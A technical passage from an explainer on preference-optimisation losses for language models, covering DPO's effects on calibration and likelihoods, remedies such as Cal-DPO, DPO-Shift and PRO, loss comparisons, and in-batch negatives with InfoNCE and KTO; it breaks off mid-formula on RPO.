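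DPO lowered ECE here. Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy, but on TriviaQA, ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell slightly. The decline in AUROC is better evidence of harm, though the training data may have caused it. On the mathematics and trivia questions, the rejected response was an empty string, which teaches a model to answer but not to tell right answers from wrong ones. The largest drop in AUROC, from 0.773 to 0.629, was on the mathematics questions.

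The four classification tasks give a fairer test because the rejected responses were wrong labels. Average ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.022 with SFT but only to 0.120 with DPO. Confident style can't explain the difference, since the responses were just labels. The loss therefore affects how much existing overconfidence training removes. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much overconfidence DPO would add to a well-calibrated model.

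*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found another sign of harm. Before DPO, a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when asked to check its work. Two versions trained with DPO flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs. They also made fewer errors, so the remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

### Repairing confidence after training

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's token scores by a constant T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest ECE on a validation set. A T above 1 makes every prediction less extreme without changing which answer is most likely. In the two-answer example, where training with β = 0.1 raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.9999, T = 11 would restore 0.7 exactly.

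Real models don't become overconfident so uniformly. Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a short SFT stage on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table shows ECE for the three models they list as trained with DPO. In each cell, the first figure is for held-out questions from the same datasets, and the second is for a new dataset, ARC-Challenge.

| Model | After DPO | Temperature scaling | Short SFT stage |
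|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed 42–60% of the calibration error on the familiar datasets but only 12–44% on the new one. SFT did better in every case but one, where the two were about equal. Xiao and colleagues call the SFT stage calibration-aware fine-tuning, but the version in the table is ordinary SFT on the correct letter, because adding a penalty on ECE made little difference. SFT didn't noticeably harm the models' writing, since GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of the original DPO models in 47–62% of comparisons.

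Too much SFT can also leave a model poorly calibrated. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy reached about 90% but calibration was poor. Adding the ECE penalty reduced Tülu's calibration error to 0.090, with an accuracy of 83%.

These results cover only multiple-choice questions, and Xiao and colleagues chose the models partly because they were badly calibrated. The official Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests, which weakens their claim that the problem is universal.

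For a choice between "Yes" and "No", temperature scaling can't improve AUROC, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. SFT can change that order, and it also spreads confidence over the range between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues showed why this spread matters with a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to only 31%. After SFT, the same change raised it from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searches.

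## Which changes to the loss hold the likelihoods in place, and what do they cost?

Temperature scaling and a short SFT stage repair a model after preference training has shifted its likelihoods, but a different loss might prevent the shift. Under DPO, the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses can fall together because multiplying both by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. A remedy must either penalize this joint fall or change the updates that produce it.

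The formulas are shorter with some notation. Write a_w for the change in the preferred response's log-likelihood since the reference model, log (p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)), and a_l for the same change in the rejected response. DPO's loss is then

L = −log σ(β(a_w − a_l))

In the earlier example, the reference model gave the two responses probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10. The high ending had probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02, so a_w is 0.69 and a_l is −1.61. The low ending had 0.02 and 0.001, so a_w is −2.30 and a_l is −4.61. DPO's loss is the same for both endings because a_w − a_l is 2.30 in each.

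### Raising the preferred response

The oldest remedy adds an SFT term, −α log p(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses this term when training a model repeatedly on its own right and wrong solutions. The term is pointwise, so it breaks the invariance. The loss is now 3.0α higher at the low ending than at the high one, because the preferred response is 20 times less likely there.

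The SFT term's weight α is easy to misjudge. With β = 0.1, DPO's gradient with respect to log p(y_w | x) starts at a magnitude of 0.05, so an SFT term with α = 0.1 has twice the gradient. If the trainer divides the SFT term by the length of a 200-token response, its gradient drops to a hundredth of DPO's. The SFT gradient also stays the same however likely the preferred response becomes, while DPO's shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios widens.

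DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when it is needed:

L = −log σ(β(a_w − a_l − λ max(0, −a_w)))

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that level, the expression inside σ becomes β((1 + λ)a_w − a_l), so the loss puts 1 + λ times as much weight on raising the preferred response's log-likelihood as on lowering the rejected one's. Both log-likelihoods can still rise by the same amount without raising the loss, but once the preferred response is below its reference level, the loss increases if both fall by the same amount.

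Neither remedy sets a target for the likelihood of the rejected response. An SFT term can even raise that likelihood, as Hong and colleagues found when they trained on preferred responses alone.

### Setting the level of both rewards

*Cal-DPO* gives each response a target of its own:

L = −log σ(a_w − a_l) + (a_w − 1/(2β))² + (a_l + 1/(2β))²

Calibrated direct preference optimisation assumes by convention that every preferred response has a true reward of ½ and every rejected one a true reward of −½. It divides these rewards by β to get the target change in each response's log-likelihood. With β = 0.1, the preferred response's log-likelihood should rise by 5 and the rejected one's should fall by 5. A pair on which people split 51 to 49 gets the same targets as a unanimous one. "Calibrated" refers to this assumed reward scale.

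A little algebra shows which part of the loss does the work. The two squared terms add up to

½(a_w − a_l − 1/β)² + ½(a_w + a_l)²

The first half is IPO's squared error with the target doubled, and it depends only on the gap. The second half breaks the invariance and is smallest when the preferred response gains as many nats as the rejected one loses. In the low ending, a_w + a_l is −6.9 and the second half adds 23.9 to the loss, compared with 0.4 in the high ending.

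When Zephyr-7b-sft, a model based on Mistral 7B, was trained on UltraFeedback with Cal-DPO, the preferred responses' implicit rewards stayed positive and kept rising, as the loss's design implies. With DPO, they fell below zero. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the scores were 3.2%, 10.5% and 21.7%, in the same order.

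It is less clear that holding the level caused the gain in mathematics. In the same experiment, a pairwise hinge loss, which the paper writes as max(0, 1 − β(a_w − a_l)), reached 33.7% on GSM8K. Like DPO, this loss does not constrain the level. But it stops widening the gap once the gap reaches the margin, so much of DPO's damage may have come from widening the gap too far.

*Cal-DPO* also compares its method directly with the two remedies above. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the output of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over the dataset's preferred response.

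| Loss | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| DPOP | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4% | 64.6% |

The SFT term made the output worse on both datasets, and DPOP helped on one and hurt on the other. All the baseline results come from Cal-DPO's own experiments, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so differences of one or two points mean little. The four-point drop for the SFT term on dialogue is harder to dismiss, and Zhao, Winata and colleagues also saw win rates fall when they added such a term.

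### Weakening the push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the preferred response's reward alone and shrink the rejected one's:

L = −log σ(β(a_w − f a_l))

Here f is slightly below 1. If both log-likelihoods fall by c, the expression inside σ falls by β(1 − f)c, so the loss rises. This penalty is small at f = 0.95, where a joint fall of 100 nats raises the loss only as much as a 5-nat narrowing of the gap.

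The effect on a single update follows from the gradient formulas given earlier. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. The step direction is now g_w − f g_l, and for a small step the log-likelihoods change in proportion to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − f (g_w · g_l)

rejected: g_w · g_l − f ‖g_l‖²

DPO made both responses less likely when g_w had length 1, g_l had length 2 and the cosine between them was 0.8.

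| f | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.52 | −2.20 | +1.68 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 0.3 | +0.52 | +0.40 | +0.12 |

For this pair, only values of f between 0.4 and 0.625 raise the preferred response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's, and they slow the growth of the gap by more than half. Yang and colleagues prove the general version of this trade-off for one step. Compared with DPO, their loss changes the preferred response's log-likelihood by (1 − f) times a weighted average of g_w · g_l, and changes a smoothed reward accuracy by (1 − f) times a weighted average of g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖². For Llama 3 8B after SFT, on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, g_w · g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs and g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖² was negative for 81.7%. So compared with DPO, the method usually raises the preferred response's likelihood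 but lowers reward accuracy.

Some of the overlap comes from poor data. In one UltraFeedback pair, the preferred and rejected responses are both "Female." DPO's gradients on the two responses cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With f = 0.95, a twentieth of DPO's usual gradient on the preferred response remains, which acts as a weak SFT step.

The theorem also suggests using f above 1 for pairs with opposing gradients, because both quantities would then improve. Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on all pairs, and Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. One reason, based on the loss formula, is that a joint fall in the two likelihoods lowers the loss when f is above 1, so training can keep improving the objective just by making both responses less likely.

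Values just below 1 had a surprisingly large effect. At f = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, against 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised likelihood, so a typical token had a probability of about 0.22 instead of about 0.05. Even f = 0.99 visibly raised the preferred responses' likelihood while leaving reward accuracy almost unchanged. One-step formulas can't explain effects this large, because they make the difference proportional to 1 − f. More likely, the small penalty for lowering both likelihoods together adds up as they fall a long way.

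On MT-Bench, however, training at f = 0.95 did no better than DPO. Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with either loss. The best fixed value for Llama was 0.9, which scored 6.74. No fixed value beat DPO for Qwen, although raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04. With 80 questions and 16 settings per model, the best setting will fairly often outscore DPO by luck. At f = 0.5 both models did clearly worse than with DPO, scoring 6.12 and 6.15.

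Yang and colleagues also report that a judge model consistently preferred their method's output to DPO's when f was close to 1. But they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours whichever method keeps that kind of answer likely.

The table of updates suggests a more exact method, which is to adjust the ratio of the pull on the preferred response to the push on the rejected one. The preferred response's likelihood rises and the rejected one's falls whenever this ratio lies between (g_w · g_l) / ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² / (g_w · g_l). In the example those limits are 1.6 and 2.5, while DPO's ratio is always 1. When the inner product is positive and the gradients aren't parallel, some ratio works, but it differs from pair to pair and changes as the model learns, so no constant f can track it. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*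 calls the permissible range a disentanglement band and uses reward calibration to rescale the gradients during training so that the ratio stays within it. This kind of remedy changes only the updates and leaves the original loss and its invariance in place.

### Bringing the other responses back

The remedies so far use only the two compared responses. Guo and colleagues return to the part of DPO's loss that needs no preference labels and that holds the likelihoods in place when the pairs cover every response. Ideally, a trainer would compute this part over all possible responses. But sampling more responses from the model is 10 to 100 times slower than training, and a few samples would still leave most responses out.

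Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) merges all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response", H. Calculating H's probability requires no sampling, because it is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In the example, H has a probability of 0.70 under the reference model, 0.58 in the high ending and 0.979 in the low ending.

For a prompt with one labelled pair, the pairwise version of PRO is, up to a constant factor,

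L = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l) + k [t(r̂_w − r̂_H) + t(r̂_l − r̂_H)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward, t(z) = −log σ(z) − log σ(−z), and the trainer sets k. The function t is lowest at zero. The loss is what DPO would use if judges had also compared each of the two responses with "anything else" and split evenly. Lowering both responses together moves them away from H, and t charges for the distance.

This also gives the loss a finite optimum on a pair that was labelled only once, which DPO's loss lacks. If the responses are long and k = 1, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards are 0.53 and −0.53. With β = 0.1, the preferred response's log-likelihood should therefore rise by 5.3 nats and the rejected one's should fall by 5.3. Cal-DPO's targets, set by convention, are changes of 5 and −5 nats.

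Guo and colleagues prove that merging the responses doesn't change the optimal likelihoods of the labelled ones, but the loss no longer distinguishes between the merged responses. They consider this acceptable because the total probability of the merged set H is fixed at the optimum and most of its members start out extremely unlikely. The first reason is weak for long responses. The compared pair has a probability of practically 0 before and after training, so H always has a probability of practically 1, and fixing that total rules out nothing. In that case, PRO only pulls each labelled response's implicit reward towards zero. A model could still shift probability from good unlabelled answers to bad ones, as happened in the refusal experiment, and the loss would not directly penalize it.

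In tests, PRO avoided a failure that DPO showed clearly. When Pythia-6.9B trained on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell sharply as training went on, while PRO's length and win rate stayed near their first measured values. The preferred responses became more likely. Guo and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, choosing the best β for each method:

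| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.7% | 4.87 | 2.4% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| PRO, pairwise | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0% |
| PRO, single responses labelled good or bad | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1% |

The second version of PRO is trained without information about which responses belonged together. A separate weight on the label-free part of the loss mattered when good examples were scarce. With 99% of the good responses removed from HH-RLHF, this version won 5.6% of comparisons at the lowest weight and 57.2% at a weight seven times higher. Multiplying β by 10 or 100 had not solved the problem.

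Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in the RLHF objective. The KL divergence comes from the function t log t, where t is a response's likelihood divided by its reference likelihood. Using another function f(t) changes the penalty and gives a DPO-like loss in which f′(t), the slope of f, replaces log t. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this loss can be derived if and only if f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. To resist displacement, f should also have its minimum at t = 1 or above, as their extension of *C2-DPO* implies. The function t log t meets only the first condition.

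They chose f(t) = ½(log t)², which meets both, and called the result SquaredPO:

L = −log σ(β a_w / t_w − β a_l / t_l)

Pipano and colleagues use a version of DPO in which β grows as a response becomes less likely. They describe the larger β as stronger regularisation that counteracts the fall in likelihood. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and report that the new loss reduced displacement, was less prone to over-optimisation and performed about as well as DPO.

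The explanation is doubtful, because SquaredPO's loss is lower when both likelihoods fall. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.36 in the high ending and about 10⁻¹⁹ in the low ending, where the rejected response's β has grown a hundredfold. The good result more likely comes from training on each pair ending early. If the preferred response stays at its reference likelihood and the rejected one's log-likelihood falls by 4 nats, DPO's weight on the pair is still 0.40, while SquaredPO's is below one in a billion. Raising the preferred response's likelihood beyond e (about 2.7) times its reference likelihood also doesn't reduce SquaredPO's loss, because log t / t peaks at t = e, where t is the ratio of the two likelihoods.

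The last table compares the two endings under each loss, all with β = 0.1. Values are comparable only within a row because the scales differ.

| Loss | High ending | Low ending |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| DPO with an SFT term, α = 0.1 | 0.676 | 0.976 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.585 | 1.256 |
| Cal-DPO | 30.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.588 | 0.595 |
| PRO, k = 1 | 3.364 | 3.435 |
| SquaredPO | 0.359 | 10⁻¹⁹ |

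### The price of fixing the level

Nearly every paper that proposes a remedy finds that it beats DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues had no method of their own to promote, and they tuned eight losses under one protocol. Every model went through SFT first, then trained on the same pairs. For most losses they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates. Four of the losses are pairwise and see only the gap. The other four are pointwise: Cal-DPO, ASFT, noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and APO-Zero, a form of anchored preference optimisation that raises σ of the preferred response's implicit reward and lowers σ of the rejected one's. (Cal-DPO contains a pairwise term too, but its squared terms judge each response separately.)

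The results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, were:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO without its SFT term | Pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 |
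| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. The average difference was about five points on each, and the standard error of a single AlpacaEval score was about 0.8 points. Pairwise losses also beat pointwise ones on Mistral 7B. So the losses that could hold the level of the likelihoods in place did worse. Cal-DPO, which had beaten DPO in its own paper, scored 3.6 points lower than DPO here.

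The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses largely closed on other tasks. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, a fairly easy task, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and APO-Zero came first. When the same model trained on UltraFeedback, a harder task for it, length-corrected win rates ranged only from 10.3% to 11.4%, though pairwise losses kept an average lead of 1.4 points on Arena-Hard. In mathematics, the two types' scores overlapped with Qwen 2.5 7B but not with Qwen 2.5 14B, where pairwise losses averaged 31.5–32.8% over six benchmarks and pointwise losses 30.8–31.0%.

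A cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only how it enters the loss. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, yet their results on AlpacaEval 2 differed by 7.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the same comparison on mathematics with two scores from other methods. The pairwise form scored higher each time, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14 billion.

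They attribute the difference to prompt-specific bias. For some prompts, a model gives both responses high scores, and for others it gives both low scores. A pairwise loss has no gradient that would shift both scores together, but a pointwise loss does. In ASFT, for example, this gradient vanishes only when σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) = 1, where r_w and r_l are the two scores. A model trained with a pointwise loss must therefore use part of its limited capacity to correct the level for each prompt, which leaves less for telling good responses from bad. If this is right, the property that lets a pointwise loss hold the likelihoods in place also takes up this capacity.

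A small simulation by Gorbatovski and colleagues supports the idea. They generated 2,000 artificial prompts, each with two scored responses, and trained tiny neural networks to pick the better response. All the losses were equally accurate without bias. The researchers then introduced bias by adding 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts. With this bias, pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well with one hidden unit, and pairwise losses did better with three. The difference vanished above four, when the network had enough capacity to learn both the bias and the ranking.

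This fits the pattern in the language models, but partly after the fact, because nothing independent places the three-billion-parameter model at the low end of the curve on UltraFeedback and at the high end on Reddit summaries. They also measured what share of the variation in trained models' scores lay between prompts. This share was higher after pairwise training for Llama 3.1 8B, as predicted, but the results elsewhere were mixed. A loss that doesn't depend on the level will leave this variation alone whether or not removing it reduces accuracy, so the measurement supports only half of the explanation.

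Cal-DPO's result also calls for caution because the best β for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0003, which sets the targets at about ±1,667 nats. No realistic run reaches them. With targets that far away, the loss raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's with almost constant, equal force, and the term that fixes the level has little effect by comparison. Even the largest β in the Llama runs, 0.003, put the targets at ±167. The comparison therefore shows that Cal-DPO produced its best responses with a very weak anchor, among settings that were all fairly weak. It doesn't test the version with targets of ±5.

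It also leaves out the SFT term, DPOP, DPO-Shift and PRO. If the prompt-bias argument is right, DPO-Shift should reduce response quality very little, because its gradient for a common shift is only 1 − f times as large as its gradient for the preferred response. PRO should reduce it more, yet Guo and colleagues found that PRO beat DPO by about two points on AlpacaEval 2, while NCA scored about one point below DPO in the same test. This is still the best evidence that a loss can hold the likelihoods in place without making responses worse, although the test covered fewer settings and Guo and colleagues were promoting their own method.

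All these experiments used fixed sets of responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't claim that the ranking of losses applies to online training, in which the model keeps generating new responses to compare. Their benchmarks also favor answers that a judge model rates highly. A developer who needs reliable probabilities, or refusals that survive training, might accept an AlpacaEval score a few points lower.

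### What developers do

Published recipes mostly use mild precautions. Meta added an SFT term with a weight of 0.2 when it trained Llama 3 with DPO, partly to stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely. For OLMo 2, released in full in 2025, the Allen Institute for AI divided the log ratios in DPO's loss by response length. This reduces the influence of length but, as in SimPO, does not constrain the common level of the two likelihoods. Hugging Face went further with SmolLM3 (2025) and replaced DPO with anchored preference optimisation, a pointwise loss. SmolLM3 has three billion parameters, the size at which pointwise losses had the smallest disadvantage in the comparison of eight.

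## How can other prompts' answers in a batch stand in for wrong answers?

A loss computed from two responses doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to any others. One way to include more responses is to use the answers to other prompts in the same training batch, which are usually wrong answers to the current prompt. Researchers call these in-batch negatives. Nobody has to write or label them, and several preference methods have trained with them successfully. They are much less useful for estimating how much probability a model gives to wrong answers, because the wrong answers that matter for this are the ones the model is likely to give.

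### Four sums over possible answers

Four quantities would help in judging or training a model, and each is a sum over responses. The first is the total probability of wrong answers,

W(x) = Σ p(y | x), over every wrong answer y

which is the chance that the model answers prompt x wrongly. The second is the average score of those answers,

Σ p(y | x) s(x, y) / W(x), over the same answers

where the score s could be a log-likelihood or an implicit reward. Comparing it with the right answer's score shows how far the right answer stands above a typical mistake. The other two quantities come from the derivation of DPO: the partition function Z(x) and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both run over all responses, nearly all of which are wrong.

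Nobody can compute any of these sums exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 tokens. The first two sums also require judging whether each sequence is wrong. Subtracting the known answer's likelihood from 1 doesn't give W(x), because the remainder includes the likelihood of every other correct wording. ORPO's 1 − P differs from this remainder because P is length-normalised.

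In-batch negatives require no text generation, whereas the obvious way to estimate W(x) is to sample responses from the model. If a judge finds 300 of 1,000 sampled responses to a prompt wrong, W(x) is about 0.30, give or take 0.015. But generating text is much slower than training on it, and the trainer would have to repeat the sampling for every prompt as the model changes.

### The table of prompts and answers

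Take K prompts with one right answer each, and score every prompt against every answer. Here are some invented scores for K = 3.

| Prompt | Canberra | Eight | Merci |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| How many legs does a spider have? | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| What is "thank you" in French? | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The diagonal holds the true pairs, and the other six cells are negatives. The usual loss for such a table is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for learning from speech, images and text. For prompt i it is

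L = −log [ exp s(x_i, y_i) / Σ_j exp s(x_i, y_j) ]

where the sum runs over all K answers. This is a softmax along one row of the table. In the first row, "Canberra" gets a share of 0.94, for a loss of 0.066. The average loss over the three rows is 0.085.

Van den Oord and colleagues show that the loss is lowest when exp s(x, y) is proportional to p(y | x) / p(y). Here both probabilities describe the data, and p(y) is how often the answer occurs across all prompts. The ideal score therefore measures how much more common an answer is after this prompt than in general, which differs from how likely it is. The logarithm of the ratio is called pointwise mutual information, and its average over true pairs is the mutual information I between prompts and answers. The average loss gives a lower bound on it:

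I ≥ log K − L

In the example the bound is 1.01 nats. Since the loss can't be negative, the bound can't exceed log K, which is 1.10 nats for three answers and 4.16 for 64. This limit is low for text. If a 100-token answer has a log-likelihood of −100 after its prompt and −150 without it, the pair's pointwise mutual information is 50 nats. A batch would need about 5 × 10²¹ answers for the limit to reach 50 nats. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) predicts the same problem with natural images, and *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) uses the limit to explain why InfoNCE fails in small batches.

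The InfoNCE bound falls short of the true mutual information even when that value is no higher than the log K ceiling. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) work out the case in which the true value is 2 bits. InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with K = 4, where log K is also 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with K = 64. They prove that no finite K is enough to reach the true value.

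More importantly for preference training, InfoNCE doesn't fix the level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves that row's loss unchanged. DPO's loss doesn't fix the level either. If a row holds only two answers, both to the same prompt, InfoNCE is the Bradley–Terry loss, and *InfoPO* (2025) derives DPO as a special case of InfoNCE. With extra negatives, the loss compares more answers with one another, but all the scores in the row can still rise or fall together.

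Ryu and colleagues remove this freedom by adding an "anchor", an extra option that means none of the K answers belongs to the prompt. The anchor adds a constant ν to the denominator. With ν = 1, the share of "Canberra" is 0.89, and it drops to 0.86 if all three exponentiated scores are halved. Plain InfoNCE gives 0.94 in both cases. The anchor made estimates of mutual information more accurate but didn't improve the learned representations on other tasks. The experiments didn't include preference training, where a fixed level might be more useful.

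### What an unbiased estimate would need

The negatives in a row are people's replies to other prompts, whereas W(x) depends on the replies this model generates to x. The negatives are therefore not a suitable sample of wrong answers, and adding up their probabilities does not give a good estimate of W(x).

Importance weights correct for sampling that favours some answers over others. The average of g(y) / q(y) over n samples drawn with probabilities q(y) estimates the sum of g(y) over all responses. This estimate has the right expected value if q is known and is above zero wherever g is. For W(x), g(y) is the model's likelihood p(y | x) if the answer is wrong and zero if it is right. For Z(x), g(y) is p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

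In-batch negatives don't reliably meet either condition. For free text, nobody knows the probability that a given answer appears as the answer to another prompt. Many plausible mistakes never appear as answers to other prompts, and reweighting the answers that do appear can't make up for the missing ones.

Even correct weights may not help much. Suppose a prompt has three possible wrong answers.

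| Wrong answer | Model's likelihood | Chance of being borrowed | Likelihood ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Second | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The weighted estimate is unbiased, since its average equals W(x), which is 0.40. But it is nearly always useless, because a batch with seven borrowed answers leaves out the near miss 93% of the time, and the estimate is then about 0.10. If the batch includes the near miss once, the estimate is about 4.4, which is impossible for a probability.

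Without weights, the result is worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, a near miss 0.3, and seven answers borrowed from other prompts e⁻⁴⁰ each. The borrowed answers' probabilities add up to only 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the model appears to make almost no mistakes, even though it gives the near miss 30% of the time. With log-likelihoods as scores, the InfoNCE loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which leaves the model with practically nothing to learn. Replacing one borrowed answer with the near miss would raise the loss to 0.41.

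Early work on speech suggested that negatives taken from other examples can be too easy to reject. Van den Oord and colleagues trained models to pick out the true continuation of a recording, then tested how well the learned features identified speech sounds. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mixture of speakers, including other moments of the same recording. It fell to 57.3% when the mixture excluded the current recording, and was 65.2% when all the negatives came from the current recording. A likely reason is that a model can reject another speaker's recording by the voice alone, without learning anything about the sounds. Similarly, a language model can reject "Merci" as an answer to a question about Australia's capital without knowing any geography.

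### KTO's reference point

The best-known preference method that estimates something from mismatched answers is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a theory of how people value gains and losses. According to the theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point. KTO trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Write r for the log-ratio log (p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)). With the default weights, the loss is

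1 − σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable response

1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average of r over responses that the trained model writes itself. Since generating those responses during training would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues shift the answers in each small batch by one place. The first prompt gets the second answer, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero:

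ẑ₀ = max(0, average of log (p(y_j | x_i) / p_ref(y_j | x_i)))

If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of −0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, their average is −0.2, and the estimate is clamped to 0. Clamping biases the estimate upwards, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. If one batch averages −0.2 and the next 0.2, the average over the two is 0 without clamping and 0.1 with it.

A larger bias can come from the borrowed answers. The KL divergence is an average over the model's own replies to x, and the model would write almost none of the borrowed answers. The model may have moved far from the reference model on its own replies while its log-ratios on the borrowed ones stay near zero. Importance weights would not correct this, because a mismatched answer's weight would nearly always be close to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their estimate biased but convenient. They also note that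 it may be too low when the model learns to avoid undesirable answers whatever the prompt, since those answers then have negative log-ratios in the mismatched pairs too.

Underestimating z₀ changes which responses training concentrates on. No gradient flows through z₀, so it affects the model only through the slope of σ, which is steepest where r equals z₀. The table gives this slope for two invented responses with β = 0.1, assuming a true KL divergence of 20 nats.

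| Response | Slope with z₀ = 20 | Slope with the estimate at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable, r = 30 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| Undesirable, r = −10 | 0.045 | 0.197 |

When the estimate is too low, the pressure to raise the likelihood of the desirable response fades early, and the pressure to lower that of the undesirable one lasts longer. Because lowering one response's likelihood can have unwanted effects on other responses, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

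The estimate still helped when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback with and without z₀. Removing it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 49.5% and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 49.0%. Two other benchmarks barely changed. DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K in the same comparison, so most of KTO's lead there came from something other than the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise skipping the estimate and setting z₀ to zero when the reference model has already been through SFT on the same desirable responses, because the estimate then approaches zero.

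In *PIPA*, Li, Wang and Liu (2025) instead interpret z₀ as the log-odds that a response to prompt x is bad rather than good. On this reading, KTO in effect assumes that these log-odds equal a KL divergence, whereas they train a small extra output layer to predict the proportion of good responses. On unpaired mathematics data, one version of their method scored 81.0% on GSM8K against KTO's 76.0% with a DeepSeek model, and 74.2% against 64.4% with a Qwen model, but the methods also differ in their loss and in how they treat individual tokens. In a more direct test, they fixed the predicted proportion at one half in another version, which lowered its GSM8K score from 78.2% to 73.5%. So a quantity that varies with the prompt helps, and a model can learn it without using other prompts' answers.

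### Contrasts weighted by similarity

Relative preference optimisation (RPO) uses borrowed answers as additional rejected responses. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, fill a table whose rows are the preferred responses in a batch and whose columns are the rejected ones. DPO uses only the diagonal, where both responses answer the same prompt. RPO applies DPO's loss to every cell:

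L = −log σ( ω_ij × [r̂(x_i, y_w,i) − r̂(x_j, y_l,j)] )

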